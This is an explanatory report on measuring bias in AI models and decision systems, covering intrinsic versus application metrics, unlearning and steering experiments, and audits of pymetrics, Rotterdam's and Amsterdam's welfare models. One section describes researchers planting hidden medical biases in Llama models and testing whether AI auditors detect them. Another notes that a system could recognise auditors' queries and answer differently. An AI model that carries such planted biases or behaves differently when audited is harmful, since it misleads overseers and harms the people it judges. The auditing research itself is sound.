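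It is hard to tell what harm an internal bias score of 1.8 represents. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) contrasts such scores with a CV filter that picks qualified men more often than qualified women, which clearly harms the women. The consequences are unclear if male names only lie closer than female names to the word "career" inside a model. Yet about a third of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed reported only internal scores.

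### Do the scores track bias in applications?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured inside a model predicts biased decisions. They made word embeddings more or less stereotyped by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart. They then built each version into an application that either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, and measured how much better the application performed for one group than another.

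Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the researchers found that WEAT did not consistently predict bias in applications. Embeddings that scored as more stereotyped produced larger gaps in a few settings, but in most, WEAT scores and gaps were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

Poorly chosen words can distort the scores. The existing Spanish test was a literal translation, and nearly all of its science and arts nouns were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to lie close together in an embedding, so the test partly measured grammar, and the researchers had to write new word lists.

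Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected a broader mismatch between the words used to measure bias in embeddings and the bias tested in applications. One of the English word lists was used to measure whether mathematics seemed more male than the arts, while the pronoun application was tested on stereotypes about jobs. When they took the words for WEAT from the pronoun test itself, WEAT scores correlated with the application's bias at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the older lists. For hate speech, even matched words gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33.

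The high figures come from favourable conditions. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to alter the embeddings, so their versions varied mainly in the one bias that both tests measured. Embeddings from different developers would differ in many other ways. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could still leave the pronoun application with a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

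Language models show a similar pattern. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared internal and application scores for 19 models and found that they generally correlated poorly. One test compared how much a model's associations varied between genders with how much the toxicity of its writing about them varied. The correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.91 when the researchers measured associations with toxic words instead of unpleasant ones. For race, the same change left the correlation at 0.41.

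The text used for the internal measurement matters too. Orgad and Belinkov measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the activations of models that guess people's occupations from their biographies. The probe's results accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of the models' outcome bias when the text was the biographies, but 2.5% when it was a separate set of sentences about jobs.

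An employer could therefore trust an internal score to predict bias only after checking it against the decisions of a similar system on similar data. After that, the score might serve as a quick check on later versions of the system.

### Making a model unlearn a stereotype

A more direct test is to weaken a stereotype inside one model and see whether its decisions become fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with three language models. They asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", offered "women" and "men" as answers, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave the stereotypical answer a probability of 78% and the alternative 22%.

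Ordinary unlearning, which trains a model away from the stereotypical answer and towards the other one, can overshoot. It moved Gemma-2-2B from choosing the stereotypical answer 81% of the time to almost never choosing it. The researchers therefore added a penalty that is smallest when the two answers are equally likely:

penalty = (probability of stereotypical answer − probability of the other answer)²

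They also penalised changes in the model's responses to neutral questions. They then trained the original and altered models to predict income, employment or credit risk from personal records. The table shows two gaps, in percentage points, before and after unlearning. The first is between the stereotypical answer and its alternative, and the second is between men and women in how often the model predicted the positive outcome.

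| Model | Stereotype gap | Income prediction | Employment prediction | Credit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 → 5.9 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 61.4 → 9.2 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 41.8 → 2.9 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The researchers also compared accuracy and error rates between men and women. Across all three measures, 23 of the 27 gaps shrank, but the changes were often tiny. Unlearning removed at least 85% of each model's stereotype gap but only about 2% to 3% of its gap in income predictions, probably because the models learned much of that gap from the income records. Llama's gap in credit predictions more than doubled.

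The improvement was statistically significant for positive predictions and error rates, but the test counted only whether each gap shrank, not by how much. It also treated nine results from three models and three datasets as independent.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers left the language models unchanged after unlearning and trained a simple classifier on their activations. Of the 27 gaps, 24 shrank. This is better evidence that a change inside the models carried over to the predictions, because the models had no further training that could overwrite it. However, unlearning adjusted the whole model, so it may have changed more than the stereotype. A comparison with models retrained for equally long on unrelated questions would help rule this out. Arzaghi and colleagues say they have not established a direct relationship in which less stereotyping always means fairer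 decisions.

### Elite surnames in Chile

A model can also have a strong stereotype that barely affects its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames. In Santiago, some surnames are concentrated among wealthy families in a few neighbourhoods.

To measure the association, the study showed each model a surname and had it divide 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, or among types of secondary school. All eight models gave the high-status options more points for elite surnames than for common ones, though for one model the difference could have been due to chance. Elite surnames also received more of these points than rare surnames with no particular status, so the models weren't just reacting to unusual names.

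The study then had the models score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its scores for the candidates differed by 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for candidates with elite surnames, though it was only 0.15 points.

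Across the eight models, the correlation between association and preference was 0.20, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. There was also very little bias to predict, and if almost no model favours elite surnames, even an excellent predictor of favouritism will show a weak correlation. The study is better evidence that a strong association needn't lead to biased decisions, because several models had the association without the bias.

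Both measurements came from the models' outputs. Abdullah X did not look at activations, so the "association" is what a model answers when asked about a surname's status. The unlearning study altered the model itself, but it also measured the stereotype gap from the model's answers. The author planned to repeat the tests and try them in English, but cancelled both plans after spending $7.10 against a limit of $6.75.

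These results are compatible with the unlearning study. The data on the Chilean candidates included explicit evidence of merit, and a model that can use such evidence may rely little on stereotypes. Arzaghi and colleagues trained their models on real records in which men and women had different outcomes, so the models could learn to use sex, or facts related to it, as a predictor.

### An internal score for competence

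In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise in a model's activations by comparing its activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". A new prompt's expertise score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

They then added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to professional questions. The expertise scores differed between some groups even when the reading level of the model's answers barely changed. For example, Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to users who described themselves as White or Black than to those who described themselves as Hispanic or Asian. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain because, according to a note on the chart, there were no significant differences for either. Differences by income were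 clearer and also appeared in the reading level of the answers.

The researchers tested whether the expertise direction could affect a decision by steering models along it while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job.

| Model | Hired with expertise lowered | Hired without steering | Hired with expertise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
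| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The experiment shows that an applicant's group can shift the expertise score and that a shift in the score can change who gets hired. It does not show that group changes who gets hired, because the two shifts may be of very different sizes. To test that, a researcher would have to shift the score only as far as a change of group shifts it, and then count how many hiring decisions change.

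Another difficulty is that steering can create a dependence that the model doesn't normally have. Lowering Llama's expertise score more than halved its hiring rate, yet Fuentes and Mueller found that its ordinary decisions depended on other attributes.

In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, the average difference between the activations for Black-sounding and White-sounding names grew from zero to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer of Gemma-3-12B. The approval rates were almost identical, so the large internal difference was a poor guide to the model's decisions. The researchers argue that the difference reveals a vulnerability, because they could make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer. That is worrying for a lender that customises a model. But to show that the internal difference made this possible, they would need to find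 that a model without it was harder to make biased.

### Can internal tools find a bias that someone planted?

In most audits, nobody knows for certain what biases a model has, so nobody can say whether the audit found them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, avoided this problem by planting biases themselves. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical exam questions with one of three faults:

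- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman
- choosing aggressive treatment when the patient was young
- choosing a low dose when the patient was Asian

They kept only models that gave the biased answer often when the patient had the relevant characteristic and much less often otherwise. For age and race, that meant giving the biased answer at least 60% of the time with the characteristic and at most 30% of the time without it. This left 163 models, of which 61 had the race bias, 59 the gender bias and 43 the age bias.

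Another language model, gemma-4-31b, acted as the auditor. It saw ten of a model's answers and could then ask up to 15 questions of its own, including medical cases it had invented. It knew that the model might be biased but not how. A third model compared the auditor's conclusion with the planted bias and scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the audits with one of three internal tools available:

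- Honesty steering pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest statements and shows the auditor the new answer beside the original one.
- The Jacobian lens lists words that the activations in the middle layers are pushing the model towards.
- A sparse autoencoder lists recognisable concepts that are active in the model.

All three tools improved the auditor's scores for the race bias. For the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points.

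In one audit of a race-biased model, the lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal". The auditor correctly identified underdosing and scored 4.44. Without the lens, it had reported only vague clinical errors and scored 3.44. In one age-biased model, steering made the model mention lithium, a drug the patient wasn't taking. The auditor looked for a bias about bipolar disorder that didn't exist, never tested the patient's age, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

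The tools helped with race bias, which was already the easiest to find. When the race-biased models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning openly relied on race 79% of the time. The equivalent figures were 44% for the gender-biased models and 9% for the age-biased models. Auditors most need internal tools when a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal its bias, so the age results are discouraging.

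The auditor could ask 15 questions but used only 3.4 turns on average when it had no internal tools, so a more persistent auditor might have done better without them. All 163 models were biased, so the experiment doesn't show how often the tools would lead an auditor to call a fair model biased. The planted biases were also strong and narrow, and their visibility varied with how well a model had kept its original abilities after training. A bias that a model picks up gradually from ordinary text might be easier or harder to find.

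Wang and colleagues tested tools for discovering an unknown bias, and their honesty steering differs from the steering audit, which shifts race or gender directly. So their results don't settle whether that audit can measure a bias someone already suspects.

### Evidence that an attribute changes the decision

An auditor who wants to show that race affects a neural network's decisions has to intervene on its activations, and the kind of intervention determines what she can conclude.

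| Internal evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the attribute from the activations | The model encodes the attribute |
| An association score is high | The model links the attribute with a stereotype |
| A very large shift along a direction changes decisions | Decisions could change under conditions that may never arise |
| A shift no larger than real applicants produce changes decisions, and a placebo shift does not | Decisions are sensitive to the attribute |
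| Removing the attribute closes a gap already measured in decisions | The attribute contributes to that gap |

The evidence in the last row is the most useful to a lender or employer. It comes from Karvonen and Marks, who removed race and gender from the activations of hiring models. To check whether any disturbance of the activations would have narrowed the gaps, an auditor can also remove random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. If the gap disappears when she removes race but remains when she removes random directions, she has good evidence that the model was using race or something closely tied to it.

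## What happened when one system was measured in more than one place?

Most experiments on model internals use invented applicants. Pymetrics' hiring software, Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which screened welfare applications, all affected real people. Outsiders have examined each of these systems in more than one place.

### The code behind pymetrics

To build a model for a job, pymetrics asks an employer to have at least 50 current employees play the games. It then trains the model to distinguish these employees from a comparison group of other players, and the model recommends applicants who play like the employees. Before releasing a model, pymetrics runs it on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who stated their race and sex. Its policy is to release the model only if the impact ratio is at least 0.8, both when the cut-off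 is the middle of the score range and when only the top 30% pass.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how auditors from Northeastern University checked in the summer of 2020 whether the software really did this. They read the code, including files from seven completed projects, and had the full data for one of them. They reported five findings:

- The code calculated impact ratios correctly for men, women and five racial or ethnic groups.
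- It did not use race or sex to train the models, or obvious proxies such as postcodes.
- The auditors fed in manipulated data about employees but could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag.
- Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. However, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
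- Some racial groups had more missing game results than others. The software filled the gaps with median values, and other ways of filling them made little difference to the impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. The company paid for the audit under a contract that Northeastern University has made public, at a price of $104,465. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable findings, and they report that the university received full payment before they delivered any findings.

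The review's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the payment. Both sides agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. The auditors also did not examine the company's yearly checks on real applicants or whether the games predict job performance. They could therefore confirm that pymetrics tested its models before release as it claimed, but not that the models treated later applicants equally.

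### The applicants pymetrics scored

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled all 1,746 positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race (10.62%) had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications.

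Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in 136 positions before correcting for the number of tests, and in 82 after. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, so about four of the 82 might be due to chance.

The affected positions account for a large share of applications partly because some of them received very many. Just under a quarter of the affected positions account for 80% of the affected applications. The z-test may have missed equally large gaps in positions with few applications.

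If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended as often as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The figures are worse for Black women than for Black applicants overall. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, and the 2020 review had, by agreement, not tested this group.

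### Why both findings can be true

The code review and the outcome study concern different groups of people. Suppose a model recommends 50% of White people and 45% of Black people in the company's test group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, so pymetrics releases the model. The people who then apply for the job may differ from the test group in age, education or experience, and the model might recommend 60% of the White applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. The ratio among applicants would be 0.70, even though the code contains no mistake.

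The review also covered very few models. Even if the auditors had counted real recommendations for seven randomly chosen positions, they would have had about a 46% chance of choosing none with adverse impact against Black applicants, assuming 10.62% of all positions had it.

According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics said that it kept testing models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. The outcome study casts doubt on how well this testing worked, but doesn't show that it didn't work, because a model that the company withdrew after a bad result would still appear in the study's four years of records.

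### What the missing race data does

Race is missing for 59.83% of the applicants in the outcome study. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The two figures may be compatible, because employers decide whether pymetrics can collect demographic data from their applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Some of those positions may have adverse impact too, and the count leaves out some people who applied to the 82 positions where they found it. The researchers therefore expect their total to be an underestimate.

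That is likely for the number of people affected, but the gap in a particular position could be larger or smaller than it appears. Suppose 1,000 Black people apply for a job and 400 state their race. The model recommends 160 of those 400, or 40%, and 55% of White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.73. If it also recommends 330 of the 600 Black applicants who did not state their race, the true rate for Black applicants is 49% and the ratio is 0.89. For this to happen, people who state their race would have to do much worse than those who don't, and there is no evidence that they do. If they did better instead, the measured ratio would hide adverse impact.

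### Why neither study found the cause

The 2020 auditors compared pairs of racial groups on each of the 64 measurements taken from the games and found statistically significant differences in 112 of 640 comparisons. The measurements could therefore act as proxies for race, which might help to explain the disparities. But the auditors made these comparisons to test how the software filled gaps in the data, and did not trace whether the differences affected recommendations.

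The choice of employees might also matter. If an employer's chosen staff are mostly White, or if managers overrate White staff, the model may learn to give higher scores to a style of play more common among White people. To test this, a researcher would need to know who the employees were and retrain the models with different ones. Bommasani and colleagues had the applicants' scores but could not see how pymetrics developed the models. They also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they could not say whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well.

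### Rejection by every employer

With records from many employers, the researchers could also check whether some people were rejected everywhere they applied, a harm that an audit of one employer would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. The pymetrics models reject 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. People who apply often may choose more selective employers, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

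One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications, so someone who plays badly once can't try again for the next job. The researchers had pymetrics score a sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. They estimated that a person applying for a wider range of jobs would need about 25 applications to be nearly certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

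Counting recommendations separately for each position revealed the racial disparities at pymetrics. Neither the code review nor audits that pooled the results revealed them. HR Dive reports that the findings surprised Sarah Bana, a co-author of the outcome study, because the company had published pooled audits that showed no measurable bias.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations involved only documents, but others included home visits in which officials reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

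*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED examined the system. They obtained the code, the training records and the model, and learned something different from each.

The code and accompanying documents showed that the city's model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of WIRED's article, adds that the system turned any general comment by a caseworker into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on a person's score.

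The code also contained a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain age, sex, district or relationship status too often. The city confirmed it had never run that test, though an official said it had run similar ones. The list of inputs showed that the model used sex, but not whether being a woman raised or lowered someone's score.

Rotterdam refused to share the training records for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found that the file behind the charts contained the real records, which the city had disclosed by accident. Only 52 people in the training records were under 27, while a representative sample would have contained about 880. The city's own evaluation ranked age as by far the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

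Internal documents also showed that about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The city had investigated others because of anonymous tips or as part of campaigns aimed at particular groups. If tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and more of the tips concern women, a model will associate women with fraud even if they commit no more of it than men.

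### Changing real people's records

Braun and colleagues used the model file to run a paired test on the real records. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for other facts. Because they also had the unaltered records, they could compare the effect of changing a single fact with the overall difference in scores between groups.

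| Characteristic | Difference between real groups | Effect of changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents appear among those flagged 1.7 times as often as their share of the data | With one child, 1.09 times as often as expected |
| Not having met the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

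Most of the disadvantage for parents came from other facts, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, the model penalised women for their sex, but they tended to have other characteristics that lowered their scores and hid part of the penalty.

The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records they had designed to resemble the real ones. On these records, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though changing a person's sex to female still raised the score. Someone who only counted flags would have concluded the model was slightly harsher on men.

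Changing all the inputs about Dutch skills together had a larger effect. The model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people when their records showed poor Dutch as when they showed good Dutch. It was more than five times as likely to flag the journalists' example of a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man. But the journalists built that example from characteristics they already knew raised the score, so it shows how far the penalties can add up rather than the usual difference between two recipients. Some of the altered records may also describe unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

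### The outcomes Rotterdam withheld

The training records did not include the labels showing whether investigators found that each person had broken a rule. Braun and colleagues therefore couldn't check whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, or whether the same score meant the same risk for both. If mothers had broken the rules more often, their higher scores might have been accurate. Even the labels wouldn't fully answer these questions, because investigators find more violations among people they investigate more often.

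The model performed poorly overall. The city's evaluation found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks find violations 21% of the time, so if the model found 50% more, about two-thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure suggests.

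Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists published their findings. External auditors had warned that some of its data could produce biased results, and the city says its own tests found bias it couldn't remove.

In this case, changing facts in real records revealed the direct penalty for being a woman. A count of flags understated that penalty in the real data and made it look like an advantage in the artificial data. Counting the training records showed that they included only 52 people under 27. A paired test could have shown that the model penalised youth, but not that it had been trained on so few young people.

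### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a more careful attempt at a similar task, predicting which new welfare applications deserved an investigation. The model used only 15 facts about an applicant, and the city left out sex, nationality and age. The city also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can read.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals.

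The city chose to equalise the "false positive share" (the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group) rather than the more common false positive rate. For the first version of the model, this choice affected which group seemed worse off.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
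| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. These results conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as needing investigation. City staff assigned those labels, and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgement.

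The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing software. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

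### Reweighting the records

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each training record counted. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of Western and non-Western applicants, and that 40% of the Western and 60% of the non-Western applicants have the label "needs investigation". The city could make both shares 50% with these weights:

| Label | Western applicants | Non-Western applicants |
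|---|---|---|
| Needs investigation | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Does not need investigation | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

A record with a weight of 1.25 influences training a quarter more than an ordinary one. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so facts that reveal nationality are less useful to the model. The numbers here are invented, but Amsterdam's weights went in these directions.

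When the city tested the new model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only the difference by nationality.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had objected that reweighting would not guarantee fairness for combinations of characteristics. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he warned that the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. The result for parents supports his broader point that correcting one difference can leave another in place or make it worse.

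### What the live pilot showed

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all new applications, and the people it flagged faced real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

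The training data gave reason to expect the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "needs investigation", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such records will tend to flag too many cases. Lighthouse Reports noted that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

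Reweighting may have overcorrected the model, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance is another possibility, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of women and 12.3% of men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but z would be only 1.6. If the rates were 30% and 24.6%, the relative difference would be the same but z would be 2.4, so chance would be a much weaker explanation.

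Only the outcomes of the live pilot revealed the new bias. The list of 15 inputs would not have revealed it because none was a protected attribute, and the earlier test had suggested that reweighting worked. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own figures showed that they too were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch applicants.

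## What access, data and money does each kind of measurement need?

Where an auditor looks for bias often depends on what the organisation will show her and who pays for her time. For example, journalists could run their own tests on Rotterdam's welfare records, but in Amsterdam they had to rely on city staff.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five levels of access. The last column of the table below matches each level to measurements of bias.

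| Access | What the auditor can do | Bias she can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit cases and see the results | Paired tests; approval rates on her own test cases |
| Grey-box | Also see some inner information, such as probabilities or certain activations | Gaps in average scores; some probes |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model through an interface, without being able to copy it | Probes, steering audits, the effects of retraining |
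| White-box | Inspect, alter and copy the whole model | The same, plus a direct reading of the weights |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documents and records of use | Who is in the records, wrong labels, the threshold, real decisions by group |

Outside-the-box access isn't a higher step on the same ladder. It opens the records but not the model, and white-box access does the reverse.

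Counting real decisions also requires the lender's records. Black-box access lets an auditor test how the lender would treat an application she has written, but it doesn't show her whom the lender approved last year.

### The case for wider access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor basis for an audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a vendor puts a filter in front of its model, she sees only their combined effect.

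Documents can help an auditor decide what to test. For instance, if the people who rated the training examples came from one narrow group, she can test for the prejudices that group is likely to hold. With the developer's test results, she can focus on what the developer hasn't tested. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead regulators and the public to stop looking for problems.

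Much of their evidence concerns dangers other than bias, such as inputs designed to make a model fail, or harmful abilities that reappear after a little retraining. The techniques for finding these are less useful to an auditor comparing loan approvals. Their argument for access to records applies more directly to bias, because querying a model, however many times, would not reveal that a label is wrong.

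### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's structure without its weights. Developers can build many different models from the same data or structure, some fairer than others, so auditors must test the finished model to learn how a particular system behaves.

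Queries also reveal little about a company's technology. An auditor can run them before the system goes into use, apply the same test to several vendors' products, and reuse it when a vendor changes its model. Cen and Alur add that human recruiters can misreport their preferences during an audit, whereas software responds as it would in practice. However, a provider that can recognise an auditor's queries could answer them differently.

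The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier review of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify that weight.

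Researchers still disagree about how much more access auditors need. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit programme to every system. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access to systems that need more scrutiny.

### Trade secrets, privacy and leaks

Companies object that auditors might leak their models or methods, and the law partly supports them. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy statute doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that European privacy law requires data processing to be necessary and proportionate.

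In New York, contracts may keep auditors from the data they need. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in audits under Local Law 144. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and auditors said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had prevented them from getting it. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Another said that some clients gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem.

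Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** The auditor works through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Alternatively, she writes her tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones.
- **Physical:** The auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors, already inspects nuclear facilities on site.
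- **Legal:** Contracts and statutes punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

With these safeguards in place, they argue, an auditor could pose no more risk than the company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But how to design the interface is still a research problem, because even partial information about a model's calculations may let someone reconstruct its weights.

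These measures protect the company's model better than they protect applicants' privacy, because an auditor who checks labels against bank statements has to read them, even in a secure room.

### How many cases does an audit need?

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested whether an auditor can finish sooner with scores or logits than with only yes-or-no decisions. A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a score, like the sum of weighted facts in the lender's model. Scores and logits are still outputs, and they show how close a decision was but not which facts led to it.

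The auditor submits one case at a time and asks whether the gap between groups exceeds a limit, here 5 percentage points. After each case she updates a measure of the evidence:

evidence = ln(likelihood of the results under the best-fitting gap above 5 points ÷ likelihood under the best-fitting gap of 5 points or less)

She reports a violation if this reaches 2.77, which means the results are 16 times as likely under a gap above the limit as under a compliant one. She reports compliance if it falls to −1.56. If it reaches neither figure before she runs out of cases, the audit is inconclusive.

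For the invented lender's 8-point gap in approvals, the evidence would be only 0.91 after all 2,000 test cases, because a true gap of 5 points could easily appear as 8 by chance. If the approval rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 6,000 cases to report a violation.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited neural networks that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They used 2018 census survey data from California and the older Adult dataset, compared men with women, and allowed up to 4,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one type of network.

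| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (mostly inconclusive) |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,757 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,512 (mostly inconclusive) |

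Logits cut the average number of queries needed to audit selection rates on the California data by 70%, while scores barely helped. For equal opportunity, logits made the California audit less conclusive, and neither scores nor logits resolved the Adult audit. Equal opportunity audits have fewer cases because they include only people who earned more than $50,000.

Individual audits varied a lot around these averages. A quarter of the California audits of selection rates that used decisions alone ended without an answer, while using all 4,000 queries instead of stopping early gave the right answer every time. On Adult, the equal opportunity audit from decisions alone was inconclusive in 80% of runs, but a simple comparison using all 3,362 available cases was always right. An auditor with enough cases may therefore do better to use them all.

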